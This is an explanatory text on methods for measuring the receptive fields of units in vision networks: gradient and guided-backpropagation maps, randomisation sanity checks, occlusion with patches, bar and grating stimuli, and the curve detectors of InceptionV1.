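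Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Spatial-temporal Effective Receptive Fields of Spiking Neural Networks*, compared ViT-B, an ordinary vision transformer, with a transformer whose units exchange brief pulses over several time steps. The pulse-based transformer had a much narrower receptive field, which they attribute to its early convolutional layers. They used random noise as input, so the fields could differ on photographs.

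Some networks of the Mamba family process image patches one after another, and this order is visible in their receptive fields. *VisionHOPE* reports a strongly directional pattern for one of these networks. *SF-Mamba* (2026) explains that another, MambaVision, scans the patches in a single direction, so a unit receives information from the lower part of the image only as far as the network's convolutions reach.

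When reading such maps, it helps to check that the gradients go all the way back to the pixels. *WovenAnchor Matcher* (2026) takes them with respect to the input of one block, and says so clearly. That input already combines information from many pixels, so the resulting map does not show a region of the image.

The other check is to look for gradients outside the calculated field, which would mean that the calculation missed a connection. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) describes such a case in sequence-labelling networks, where a normalisation step that pools over the whole sequence supplies context from outside the nominal field.

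### Maps for one unit on one image

Without the averaging, the same backward pass gives a map for one unit on one image. For the second unit in the first section's table, the gradient is +1 at pixel 4 and −1 at pixel 2. To divide the activation among the pixels, the analyst can multiply each gradient by the pixel's value. This gives 5 and −1, which add up to the unit's activation of 4. In a deeper ReLU network, the products still add up to the activation if there are no biases.

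Plain gradient maps often look noisy, and two older methods produce cleaner ones by changing how the backward signal passes through ReLU. The deconvolutional network, which Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus applied to trained image classifiers in 2014, passes back every positive signal, whether or not the unit was active. Guided backpropagation passes a signal back only if it is positive and the unit was active. The table compares the plain gradient with these two methods for four units.

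| Unit's sum before ReLU | Signal from above | Plain gradient | Deconvolutional network | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | −6 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| −4 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A negative signal means that an intermediate unit lowers the target's activation. Dropping these signals removes much of the clutter, but it also removes evidence of what inhibits the target. The values that reach the pixels are no longer gradients, so they do not measure the effect of changing a pixel.

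### Blank maps

If ReLU sets the target unit to zero, its gradient map is blank. Luo and colleagues had this problem in their random networks, where the central unit was often inactive. When maps are averaged over many images, the blank ones lower every value, and the shape of the average can depend on only a few images. The analyst can take the gradient of the target's value before ReLU, or average only over images that activate the target and report how many there were.

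An active unit can have a blank map too. Suppose a small network computes

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

from two pixels. If both pixels are 1, f is 1. A small change in either pixel has no effect, so both gradients are zero. Yet setting both pixels to 0 reduces f to 0. The unit is saturated, because one bright pixel is enough and the second adds nothing.

Integrated gradients can recover the missing influence by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a starting image to the real one. On the way from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both gradients are 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so each averages 0.5. Multiplying by the change in each pixel gives each a share of 0.5, and the shares add up to the full activation of 1. But the shares depend on the starting image. From (1, 0), where f is already 1, both are zero.

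### Randomising the weights

A clear map can also mislead, and this is harder to notice. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, requires a map to depend on what the network has learned. For example, the gradient of a linear function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the map. The paper proposes replacing a trained network's weights with random ones and comparing the maps before and after. One version randomises the layers cumulatively, from the last to the first. Another randomises one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in the others.

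The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports that plain gradient maps change greatly under the cascading test, while guided backpropagation gives a similar map even when the entire network is random. It concludes that guided backpropagation is essentially an edge detector.

A two-pixel patch shows how this can happen. Suppose the patch has values (2, −1) relative to average brightness, and the first layer has the filters (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Only (1, 0) and (0, −1) are active on this patch. Guided backpropagation adds up the active filters with weights that are never negative. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.4, the result is (0.7, −0.4), which has the same signs as the patch. Other positive weights change the size of the two numbers but not their signs. With plain gradients, the weights can be negative. Weights of −0.7 and 0.4 would give (−0.7, −0.4), which no longer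 resembles the patch. In a 2018 mathematical analysis, Nie, Zhang and Patel likewise described guided backpropagation and the deconvolutional network as partly reconstructing the image.

Multiplying the gradient by the input can also leave the input visible in the map, regardless of what the network has learned. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows such a map for a handwritten 3, with the digit still visible even though the network was trained on randomised data. If the background pixels are zero, their products are zero whatever the gradients are, so the outline of the digit survives. With layer-wise relevance propagation, a bird remained visible after several blocks of VGG-16 were randomised. The paper proposes modified versions of both methods that remove much of this structure.

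### Replies to the randomisation tests

One objection to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* is that two maps can agree for reasons other than a faulty method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) treats the test as a causal experiment on how the choice of network affects the map, and argues that the task can confound it. For example, if every image contains one object on an empty background, even a random network has little else to respond to, so a good method could highlight the object for both the trained and the random network. On tasks designed to reduce such confounding, guided backpropagation and plain gradients did equally well. This weakens the case that the original test alone proves guided backpropagation useless, but it does not remove the problem in the two-pixel example, where the signs of the map follow the image whatever positive weights arrive from above.

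The outcome also depends on how the analyst randomises the weights and compares the maps. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves the backward gradients unmodified was sensitive to randomisation. For integrated gradients on an Inception network, the rank correlation between the maps fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomised. The paper also suggests that random weights may make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. Some of the change in a map may therefore be added noise, which would make a method look more faithful than it is.

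Correlation can be low even when an outline is still visible. If randomisation flips the signs of many pixels inside the digit 3 but leaves the background at zero, the signed values may hardly correlate while a viewer still sees a 3. Comparing absolute values as well would reveal the remaining similarity. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which applies the cascading test to a vision transformer, reports two measures of correlation, one of which showed greater similarity than the other.

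Passing the test is only weak evidence that a method works. A method that used the weights only to seed a random-number generator would pass, because its map would change completely whenever the weights changed, even though all its maps would be meaningless.

For a hidden unit, the cascade has to start at the unit's own layer. Layers above it do not affect its activation, so randomising them leaves every method's map unchanged, which an analyst could mistake for a failure. If the map of a conv4 unit in AlexNet looks the same after conv4 and all the layers below it have been randomised, its details come from the photograph and the method, and are not evidence of what the unit has learned to detect.

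## Measuring influence by covering parts of the image and by test patterns

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change to a pixel. An analyst can instead cover part of the image, run the network again and compare a unit's activation with and without the cover. This requires no backward pass and can reveal influence where the gradient is zero. The region where covering the image changes the activation is the unit's empirical receptive field.

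In the row of pixels from the first section, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 2, 2, the second unit subtracts pixel 2 from pixel 4 and has an activation of 4. The analyst covers one pixel at a time by replacing it with the row's average, 2.75. Covering pixel 4 lowers the activation by 2.25, covering pixel 2 lowers it by 1.75, and covering any other pixel has no effect. The list of decreases (0, 1.75, 0, 2.25, 0, 0, 0, 0) is a discrepancy map.

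### Covering photographs with small random patches

In their 2014 study of scene recognition, Zhou and colleagues mapped two networks with AlexNet's architecture. One had learned to classify the objects in ImageNet, and the other had learned 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and streets, from 2.4 million photographs. The procedure for each channel was as follows:

1. Run about 200,000 images through the network, roughly half showing scenes and half showing objects, and select those that activate the channel most.
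2. Make many copies of each selected image, each with a random patch of 11 by 11 pixels in a different place. The patches lie on a grid with a stride of 3 pixels, which gives about 5,000 copies per image.
3. Run the copies through the network and record how much the activation changes from its value on the original image. These changes form one discrepancy map per image.
4. Shift each map so that the location of the unit with the highest activation is at the centre.
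5. Average the shifted maps.

The table gives the resulting widths in pixels, treating each field as a square.

| Layer | Theoretical | Empirical, scene network | Empirical, object network |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 |

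In the scene network, the empirical field is 94% as wide as the theoretical field at pool1 but only 37% as wide at pool5, where it covers about 14% of the area. The close match at pool1 is weak evidence that units there use their whole field, because a patch 11 pixels wide cannot resolve much detail in a field 19 pixels wide. The ± values also grow with depth. If they are standard deviations across channels, which seems likely, channels with the same theoretical field size differ considerably in how much of it they use.

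The two networks learned from very different photographs, yet the average sizes of their receptive fields differ by less than 2 pixels in every layer, although the patterns the networks respond to differ much more.

### Asking people to name what the regions contain

For each channel, Zhou and colleagues took the 60 images that activated it most, cropped them to the areas of high activation, and showed them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers named the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six groups: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes. Each task also included three images that should not fit, and workers could submit their answers only if they had marked all three.

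A channel's precision is the percentage of its images that fit the theme. If a worker names the theme "lamp" and marks 9 of the 60 images as wrong, the precision is 85%. About 60% of the channels in each layer had a precision above 75%, and the analysis of themes covers only these.

Simple elements and colours were more common themes in pool1 and pool2, while objects and scenes were more common in conv4 and pool5. The scene network had more channels for objects than the object network did, although it was trained only on scene labels. In its pool5 layer, 15 channels responded to buildings, 9 to people and 6 to lamps, often to different types or sizes. The object network had more channels for object parts, and 15 of its 256 pool5 channels responded to dogs, which are common among ImageNet's classes.

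Zhou and colleagues also investigated why the scene network had learned these particular objects. The number of channels that detected an object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appears in a set of annotated scenes, and at 0.84 with how often it was the most useful object for identifying a scene. Usefulness therefore seems to matter more than frequency. But 115 of the 256 pool5 channels did not detect objects, so the network may also rely on textures or parts.

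Precision has two weaknesses as a measure of what a channel detects. The worker who names the theme also judges the images, so a vague name such as "indoors" can score higher than a specific one. The 60 images also all come from the top of the ranking, so a channel with 100% precision for lamps could still fail to respond to most lamps, or respond moderately to many other things.

### Patch size, stride and number of images

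A small patch shows more detail, but it may remove too little to change the activation. A large patch has a greater effect, but the analyst cannot tell which part of the covered area caused it. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) mapped which parts of radar images a flood detector relied on. Larger patches gave higher relevance estimates and coarse, fragmented maps that did not follow the structures in the images. Smaller patches gave finer maps but took much longer.

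*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses patches 3, 17 and 65 pixels wide and averages the drop in the network's output. The largest patches usually cause the largest drops and can dominate a plain average, so it would be worth rescaling the maps before combining them. The study centred a patch of each size on every pixel, which would require 150,528 passes through the network for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Mapping one image across 60 versions of the study's models took about two hours.

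The stride determines most of the computation. On a 227-pixel image, an 11-pixel patch with a stride of 3 has 73 × 73 = 5,329 positions. A stride of 6 reduces this to 1,369, and the patches still overlap. An analyst studying a single unit can also skip every patch that lies entirely outside the unit's theoretical receptive field. For a pool2 unit, whose field is 67 pixels wide, this leaves about 680 of the 5,329 positions.

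Fu sets the patch width to one tenth of each layer's theoretical receptive field and the stride to half the patch width. For AlexNet's conv5, this means a 16-pixel patch, a stride of 8 and roughly 400 copies per image. This keeps the relative resolution similar across layers, but the larger patches used for deeper layers also remove larger structures.

In *Context-Aware Single-Shot Detector*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) mapped receptive fields in the layers of a VGG16 network used for object detection. They used the same images for all channels, which saves a great deal of computation because one pass through the network gives the activations of every channel. The average receptive-field sizes they measured with 100 images differed by at most 0.1 pixels from those with 300. These are averages over whole layers, and a single channel may need more images.

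They also give an explicit rule for turning a map into a size. The rule is to centre a window as wide as the theoretical field on the map's highest value, count the pixels at or above the window's average, and take the square root of the count. The last convolutional layer, conv5_3, had an empirical width of 104 pixels and a theoretical width of 196.

The measured width depends heavily on the rule. In a map of pure noise, about half the pixels exceed the average, so the rule would give 71% of the theoretical width. The measured widths range from about 70% of the theoretical width in conv2 to 53% in conv5_3. Centring each map on its own highest value also guarantees a peak in the middle, even if the map contains only noise.

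Xiang and colleagues compared their measured sizes with a curve based on the square root of the theoretical width, following the path-counting argument. The curve is off by up to 9 pixels. They attribute these deviations partly to pooling, which the simplest case of the argument leaves out. A straight line, 3.5 pixels plus 54% of the theoretical width, fits all 14 layers to within about 5 pixels.

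### Centring the maps

Centring matters because the same channel may respond most strongly at different positions in different images. The correct centre is the centre of the unit's theoretical receptive field. Estimating the position by stretching the activation grid over the image would blur the average.

The pixels that most influence a unit may not lie at the centre of its theoretical receptive field, even when that centre is calculated correctly. *FAME* (2026) compared face-recognition networks of different depths. In the shallowest, each position in the last grid depended mainly on the pixels beneath it. In the deeper ones, positions at the top of the grid depended on the middle of the face. Averaging centred maps from such a network would combine regions that lie in different directions from the centre. The analyst can detect this by averaging the maps separately for units near the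 top, middle and bottom of the grid.

An averaged map can also show a wider region than the one that matters in any single photograph. If a channel responds to an eye anywhere within a 60-pixel area, each map may show a spot the size of the eye, while the average shows the whole area. The individual maps are therefore worth keeping.

### When the patch itself excites the unit

A patch removes information from the image but also adds something new. In the row of pixels, the fourth unit subtracts pixel 4 from pixel 6. Both pixels have a value of 5, so the unit's activation is 0. Replacing pixel 4 with 2.75 raises the activation to 2.25 because the replacement creates an edge.

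The fill can also change which pixels look most important. For the second unit, the average fill lowers the activation by 2.25 at pixel 4 and by 1.75 at pixel 2. A black fill (value 0) lowers it by 4 at pixel 4 but raises it by 1 at pixel 2.

No fill is neutral for every unit. Fu, like Zhou and colleagues, used random noise, which contains no large shapes, but notes that it may hardly change the activation of a unit that responds to fine detail. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) describes a method that exchanges 16-by-16-pixel patches between images. This fill looks like part of a photograph, but it has visible borders and may contain the pattern under study.

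Softening the patch's edges removes one source of error. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image–Neural Latent Representation Alignment*, studied a network trained to match images with recordings from the visual cortex of mice. They blended each area into its local average brightness, using a Gaussian weight that was 1 at the centre and had a standard deviation of 4 pixels. They moved this soft patch in steps of 2 pixels and measured the change in the network's whole output map. They repeated the procedure five times with identical settings and averaged the results, which helps only if something varies between runs, such as a random fill.

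An average image had about six separate areas of high influence, with an average size of 148 pixels. Wang and colleagues conclude that the representation combines several local features. But their method smooths the map twice, first when it covers part of the image with a patch and again when it spreads each measured change over the covered area. If the change is proportional to how much the patch covers, even one influential pixel would produce an area of about 100 pixels. The measured size is therefore close to the smallest that the method can show.

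Recording whether the activation rose or fell helps to find cases in which the patch itself excites the unit. A rise can also mean that the patch hid something inhibitory, and repeating the measurement with a different fill helps to distinguish the two. If the activation rises only with a noise fill, the noise is probably the cause. For a whole dataset, *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (2026) calculates the share of the most active pixels in an activation map that lie on the covered area. A high share suggests that the network responds to the cover.

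### When redundant evidence hides a region

Covering one place at a time also fails when the rest of the image contains enough evidence to keep the activation high. The unit U from the first section takes the largest of the six activations in the row. Two of them equal 4, one from pixels 2 and 4 and the other from pixels 3 and 5. If the analyst replaces any single pixel with 2.75, at least one of these two activations stays at 4, so U also stays at 4 and the discrepancy map is zero everywhere. Covering pixels 4 and 5 together lowers U to 2.25.

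If a photograph shows both of a dog's eyes, covering one might barely change the response of a channel that responds to eyes, because the other is still visible. Larger patches can help only if they cover all the redundant evidence at once. Testing every pair of the 5,329 patch positions would take about 14 million passes per image.

*Inference Dynamics* (2026) masked the area of a visual cue in the intermediate layers of image classifiers instead of in the pixels. A narrow mask could stop affecting the prediction while a broader one still did. This is consistent with the evidence spreading to neighbouring positions, but in deep layers even the largest masks often failed to control the prediction.

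Removing parts cumulatively takes less computation than testing every combination. Zhou and colleagues did this for whole scenes, using photographs in which people had outlined the objects. They repeatedly removed the object whose loss reduced the correct class's score least, and stopped when the network misclassified the image. In bedroom images, the bed remained at the end in 87% of cases, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. The remaining objects are nearly enough for the classification, but they may not include everything that contributed to it, because the procedure may discard one of two interchangeable lamps early on.

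### Mapping units with bars, as physiologists do

Physiologists usually look for a cell's receptive field by moving a simple shape across the visual field. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair studied units in a convolutional network as an electrophysiologist would study cells. Many units responded to curved boundaries regardless of position, much like cells in V4, a middle stage of the primate visual system. Fu, working in the same laboratory, tested whether simple shapes can also locate a unit's receptive field.

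Fu showed 33,984 black or white bars to units in AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18. The bars had four lengths, from 3/32 to 24/32 of the theoretical field's width, three width-to-length ratios and eight orientations, and their positions covered the whole field. To make a map, he kept every bar that produced at least half the activation of the best bar, drew each one in white on an empty background, multiplied each drawing by the bar's activation, and added the results. A second map used the bars that lowered the activation most. He left out the earliest layers, whose fields are too small for distinct bars.

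The reference maps came from natural images. For each channel, Fu found the 100 patches that activated it most among 50,000 photographs, computed a guided backpropagation map for each patch and averaged the maps. In AlexNet's conv3 to conv5, most of the resulting fields were centred and roughly Gaussian, without distinctive shapes. This surprised Fu, so he checked the maps with a method that does not use gradients, covering parts of the same kind of patches with noise. The two sets of maps correlated almost perfectly, which supports the reference maps as a guide to location. However, the correlation probably overstates the agreement, because, as Fu points out, the many near-zero pixels around the border raise correlations between such maps.

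In AlexNet's conv2, the horizontal centres of the bar maps and the reference maps had a correlation of 0.81 for excitation and 0.56 for suppression. The excitation figure covers the 151 of 192 channels for which a Gaussian fitted both maps well. The correlation fell quickly in conv3 to conv5, and it declined similarly in VGG16. In ResNet18 it rose and fell from layer to layer, possibly because of the shortcut connections. The theoretical receptive fields of some of ResNet18's last layers are larger than the image.

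The correlation declines partly because the reference fields are centred from conv3 onwards, and two sets of positions cannot correlate strongly if one of them hardly varies. But the bar maps in these layers also drifted away from the middle and overlapped less with the reference maps, so the method itself becomes less accurate.

Fu tested two explanations for this, besides possible errors in the reference maps:

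- Bars may not activate the units enough. In AlexNet, no unit responded more strongly to a bar than to its best natural image. The best bar usually produced less than half the average activation of the ten best images, and many units had no positive response to any bar, which left their maps blank.
- The units may respond to colours. Fu therefore tried 135,936 bars in eight colours on a grey background. They corrected some maps, including that of a conv3 unit that responds to magenta, but accuracy still declined with depth. A unit's sensitivity to colour did not predict how well black and white bars could map it.

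The first explanation has more support. Units beyond the early-to-middle layers probably need a combination of texture, colour and shape that no bar contains, so the few bars that weakly activate them are a poor guide to where their field lies. Fu's maps also exaggerate the size of the field, because he added the whole bar even if only one end had activated the unit. The error was worse with 113,280 striped discs (sinusoidal gratings), whose maps consisted largely of overlapping circles.

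### Gratings, rings and reverse correlation

Gratings are better suited to measuring which stripes a unit responds to most strongly than to locating its receptive field. A grating that fills the image cannot locate the field because it covers every position equally. *IRIS* (2026) uses gratings to measure how units in vision transformers respond to 36 orientations, and *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) shows gratings that fill the whole image to models of the mouse visual cortex.

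Rings and wedges give more information about position. *Beyond topography* (2025) showed small convolutional networks a wedge at 36 angles and rings of 13 sizes, to find the direction and distance from the centre at which each unit responds most. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) adapted a related method from brain imaging and kept only the units whose preference for a position passed a statistical test. Such a test removes unreliable maps, but it may also exclude units that have a definite receptive field and don't respond to rings or wedges.

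Reverse correlation estimates the pattern a unit responds to without assuming a particular shape. The analyst shows the network many varied patterns and averages them, weighting each by the activation it produced. For a linear unit and suitable random patterns, the average is proportional to the filter. The average fails for a unit that responds equally to a pattern and its negative. For example, if a single pixel x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and the activation is x², the weighted average is 0. But the weighted variance is 1, compared with 2/3 unweighted, which shows that the pixel affects the activation.

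*Reconstructed spatial receptive field structures by reverse correlation technique* (2021) applied both calculations to every convolutional layer of VGG16 and used covariances between pixels to extend the variance to whole patterns. In the middle layers, blocks 3 and 4, the covariance method recovered fields that predicted which patterns a unit preferred. This suggests that bars suit middle layers less well than patterns that allow for nonlinear responses.

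### Comparing the three kinds of receptive field

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) contrasts the many forward passes needed to cover an image with the single backward pass of gradient methods. Covering patches instead of single pixels reduces the computation roughly in proportion to the patch's area but produces a coarser map. Unlike gradient methods, covering shows the analyst the effect of a large change and requires access only to the unit's activation.

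| | Theoretical | Effective | Empirical |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Widths, strides, padding and connections of the layers | Weights, input images and a backward pass | Input images and the unit's activation |
| Cost | A short calculation for the whole layer | One forward and one backward pass per image and unit | One forward pass per patch position, or about 5,000 per image with the 2014 settings |
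| What it can miss | Differences in influence within the region, and differences between channels | The effects of large changes when a unit is inactive or saturated, and influences that cancel in an average | Redundant evidence, and details smaller than the patch |
| What it can wrongly include | Pixels that fall in the gaps of dilated filters | Noise, if the gradients are close to zero | Places where the patch itself excites the unit |
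| What the size depends on | The architecture, and near the border the unit's position | The threshold, the images and whether the gradients are squared | The threshold, the images, and the size and fill of the patch |

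## Using both methods on one unit

A measured receptive field shows which part of a photograph activates a unit, but not which pattern there causes the activation. An optimised image suggests what the pattern is, but can mislead about its size and where it has to appear. Analysts can apply both methods to the same unit and use each to check the other.

Suppose a channel in AlexNet's conv4 is most active on photographs of dogs. The analyst could proceed in this order:

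1. Compute the theoretical field of the most active unit, which in conv4 is 131 pixels wide. Nothing outside it can have contributed to the activation. This rules out the dog's lead, for instance, if the lead lies elsewhere in the photograph.
2. Crop the strongest real images to this field, along with some from the middle of the ranking. Each strongly activating crop rules out any description that requires something the crop lacks. If several crops show only a head, the channel does not need a whole dog.
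3. Measure the region that matters by covering parts of the field, first singly and then together. If the activation stays high with the eyes, muzzle and background all covered, the unit did not need them in that photograph.
4. Optimise an image for the same unit, on a canvas that fits its field. If the image activates the unit strongly and contains no eyes, the unit does not require eyes. The image cannot show that everything it does contain is necessary.
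5. Write down a description of the pattern and its place, the most plausible alternative, and what each predicts for particular images. The description might be "a pointed, furry ear" and the alternative "any pointed shape". This step rules nothing out, but it keeps the analyst from adjusting the description to fit the results.
6. Test the predictions on new photographs and on edited ones. If the unit responds to ears but not to pointed leaves of the same size, "any pointed shape" is wrong.

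The order matters because each step supplies settings for later ones. The theoretical field determines the size of the crops, the area worth covering and the size of the canvas. The measured region then provides a size to compare with that of the optimised pattern.

Cropping can introduce its own error, because preprocessing code often enlarges every image to the network's standard size. Enlarging a 131-pixel crop to 227 pixels would make the ear 1.7 times as large. It is safer to leave the photograph at its original size and replace everything outside the field with grey. The unit's activation should not change, apart from rounding, so this also checks whether the field was calculated correctly.

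Painting over the dog's ear in a photograph removes the ear but may add a visible border. As a control, the analyst should make an edit of the same size elsewhere in the receptive field, such as on the dog's cheek, and compare the two edits' effects on the unit.

### Canvas size and content outside the field

On a canvas 227 pixels wide, the middle unit of conv4 has a receptive field that runs from pixel 48 to pixel 178, both horizontally and vertically. The pixels outside it make up two thirds of the canvas, and the unit's gradient with respect to them is exactly zero. If the ascent adjusts pixels directly and uses no random shifts, these pixels keep their starting noise, or fade to grey under an L2 penalty.

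A Fourier parameterisation with scaled frequencies creates patterns even in pixels outside the unit's receptive field, where the gradient is zero, because every wave spans the whole canvas. For example, in a row of four pixels, a unit whose activation is the value of pixel 1 has the gradient 1, 0, 0, 0. Gradient ascent adjusts the strengths of the row's waves, and the parameterisation scales the fastest wave, which alternates from pixel to pixel, by ½. A step of size 1 then changes the four pixels by 0.81, 0.19, −0.19 and 0.19. Without the scaling, the waves would cancel everywhere except at pixel 1. Adam's separate step sizes can also disrupt this cancellation.

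Image content outside a unit's receptive field cannot affect the unit's activation, so it is not evidence of what the unit detects, even if it looks like part of an animal. This also applies to images from a generator, which always produces a complete picture, including the area outside the field.

The canvas should be large enough to hold the whole field, or the zeros the network adds at the borders will influence the unit. For conv4, a 131-pixel canvas is just large enough for the middle unit. Random shifts can spread the pattern, so they require more room. The recipe in *Feature Visualization* shifts the image by up to 24 pixels in total, so a 195-pixel canvas, with 32 pixels on each side of the field, is reasonable. Before interpreting the result, the analyst should grey out everything outside the field and measure the activation again without transformations.

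With a channel objective, the picture's size is even less informative about the receptive field, because the objective rewards a copy of the pattern at each of the 169 conv4 positions on the 227-pixel canvas. Doubling the canvas's width and height makes room for about four times as many copies, each roughly the same size as before. The distance between copies does not measure the field either, because neighbouring conv4 units are only 16 pixels apart and their fields overlap.

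An analyst can measure the pattern by optimising an image for a single unit and then trimming it. Walker, Sinz and colleagues did this in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019), with images optimised on a model of brain cells. They marked the pixels that deviated strongly from the average brightness, drew a convex outline around them and blurred its edge. They then shrank the outline in small steps until the model's response to the masked image fell below 90% of the original. The final mask encloses the part of the image that produces most of the response, and an analyst can compare its size with that of the region measured on photographs.

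### When the results disagree

Suppose the optimised image shows a whole dog, but covering parts of photographs changes the activation only at an ear. The rest of the dog may lie outside the unit's receptive field, in which case greying it out leaves the activation unchanged. If it lies inside, an image prior may have added it. To check, the analyst can cover everything except the ear in the optimised image. If the activation hardly falls, the rest of the dog contributes little to it, and an image made with a weaker prior will probably show only the ear.

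The measured region may also be incomplete because the photographs contain redundant evidence. The table lists made-up activations for two units that would produce the same map if the analyst covered one place at a time.

| Photograph | Unit that needs only the ear | Unit that needs the ear and at least one eye |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 20 | 20 |
| Ear covered | 5 | 5 |
| One eye covered | 20 | 20 |
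| Both eyes covered | 20 | 8 |
| Everything except the ear covered | 20 | 8 |

Only the last two rows distinguish the units. Showing the ear alone is the more efficient test because the analyst doesn't have to guess which other parts can substitute for each other.

Sometimes the measured region extends beyond the theoretical field. A narrow fringe is normal, since a patch 11 pixels wide still touches the field when its centre is 5 pixels outside. A wider fringe suggests either a connection the calculation missed, such as a squeeze-and-excitation module, or a misaligned map. Changing pixels well outside the field shows which is the cause, because those pixels can affect the activation only through a missed connection.

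If the optimised pattern is smaller than the measured region, the unit may respond to the pattern in several places, all of which show up in an averaged map. This is probably the explanation if the activation stays high when the pattern is moved across the field. If the activation falls sharply and the map for each photograph also shows a large region, the unit probably uses surroundings that are missing from the optimised image.

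Different tests can also suggest different patterns. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh et al., 2020) describes channel 406 in layer mixed4a of InceptionV1, which appeared to detect upward-facing curves but also responded at two other angles. Real images that activated it showed the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. Cammarata and colleagues therefore regard it as a detector of tilted circles, which would account for the extra angles. Comparing the channel's responses to complete ellipses and single arcs would test this interpretation.

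The two methods can also produce different activation strengths. If an optimised image activates the unit far more than any photograph does, higher contrast may be part of the reason, so the analyst should repeat the comparison with brightness and contrast matched. If the optimised image activates the unit less than the best photograph does, the usual cause is that the ascent stopped at a poor local maximum or that the regularisers were too strong. Starting the ascent from that photograph with weaker regularisers should reach a higher activation.

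### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week studying ten channels in InceptionV1's mixed3b layer, but spent months. They wanted to establish that curves themselves activate these channels, that many kinds of curve do so, that the channels have no second function, and that together they cover all orientations. They used channel 379 for the most laborious tests. Its theoretical receptive field is 91 pixels wide because it belongs to the branch with filters of width 5.

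The optimised images always showed curves, even with a diversity term. This suggests that no second pattern activates the channel about as strongly as curves do, in the way that cars also activate the channel for cats and foxes, but another pattern could still activate it weakly. Cammarata and colleagues therefore examined the channel's values before ReLU across the dataset. The average was about −200, and only 11% of the values were above zero. They then sampled random image crops from across the whole range of values.

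| Value before ReLU | Typical crops |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like those in the optimised image |
| Weakly positive | Curves that are too flat, slightly turned or otherwise imperfect |
| Near zero | Straight lines, images without arcs, and some curves turned by about 45 degrees |
| Strongly negative | Curves turned by more than 45 degrees |

Many of the strongest crops showed clocks, so the channel could have been detecting either clocks or curves. Before ReLU, the channel's value is a weighted sum of mixed3a activations plus a constant, so each activation times its weight is that input's exact contribution. Cammarata and colleagues optimised images to show the mixed3a channels that contributed most, and these images traced the curves in the crops, which suggests that the channel was responding to curves. Covering the clocks' hands and numerals while leaving the rim visible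 would test this more directly.

Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 crops by hand without seeing their activations. He sampled them from activation ranges of width 100 and labelled each as a curve, an imperfect curve, an opposing curve or unrelated. Activation separated the labels well, but many crops without a visible curve still activated the channel. When the researchers traced the contributions in these crops, they found faint curves that he had missed. These traced contributions are weaker evidence than the blind labels, because the inputs to a curve detector include simpler curve detectors. A picture of their contributions might look curved even where a crop contains only a faint edge.

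Strong activations are also very rare. To balance strength against frequency, Cammarata and colleagues multiplied each activation by its probability. An activation of 500 on 0.1% of crops then counts as much as one of 50 on 1%. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the channel's output. The researchers attribute the other 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the channel by mistake. That is plausible, but 45% is large enough that the channel could also have a second function at weak activations.

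In two further experiments, the researchers varied the curves directly. In one, they rotated natural images and found that each of the ten channels had a bell-shaped response that peaked around its own preferred angle, with one channel's response rising as its neighbour's fell. In the other, they drew artificial curves at different orientations and radii. The best drawings raised a channel's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its dataset average, and changes in colour or fill made little difference. However, barely visible changes in orientation or radius could move the activation by several standard deviations, so the description "detects curves at this angle" is a better guide to the general trend than to the response to an individual drawing.

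The channels also responded somewhat to straight edges, so the researchers used angles made of two straight lines to test whether any shape with the right orientation would activate them. A channel responded when either line matched part of its preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle resembled that curve. Rounding the corner raised the activation further. These results make it unlikely that orientation alone explains the response.

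The claim that the ten channels cover all orientations held less well. Their combined tuning had two large gaps and some smaller ones, though channels for double curves partly filled them. Gorton later used sparse autoencoders to find features for several of the missing orientations. For mixed3b, the autoencoder had eight times as many features as the layer has channels. Some channels that had seemed uninterpretable contributed to interpretable features, so a survey of single channels can miss part of a family.

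The optimised images also unexpectedly showed short lines at right angles to the curve. The same lines appear in networks trained on scenes instead of objects. They might reflect wheel spokes and clock markings, help to detect fur, or be a side effect of how the network builds its curve detectors, but none of these explanations is established.

The weights provide a different kind of evidence. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) label the weights between two layers with optimised images of the channels those weights connect. They can also make one optimised image for each position in a filter. For a car detector, these images showed windows in the upper positions and wheels in the lower ones, so they gave both the pattern and its place in the receptive field.

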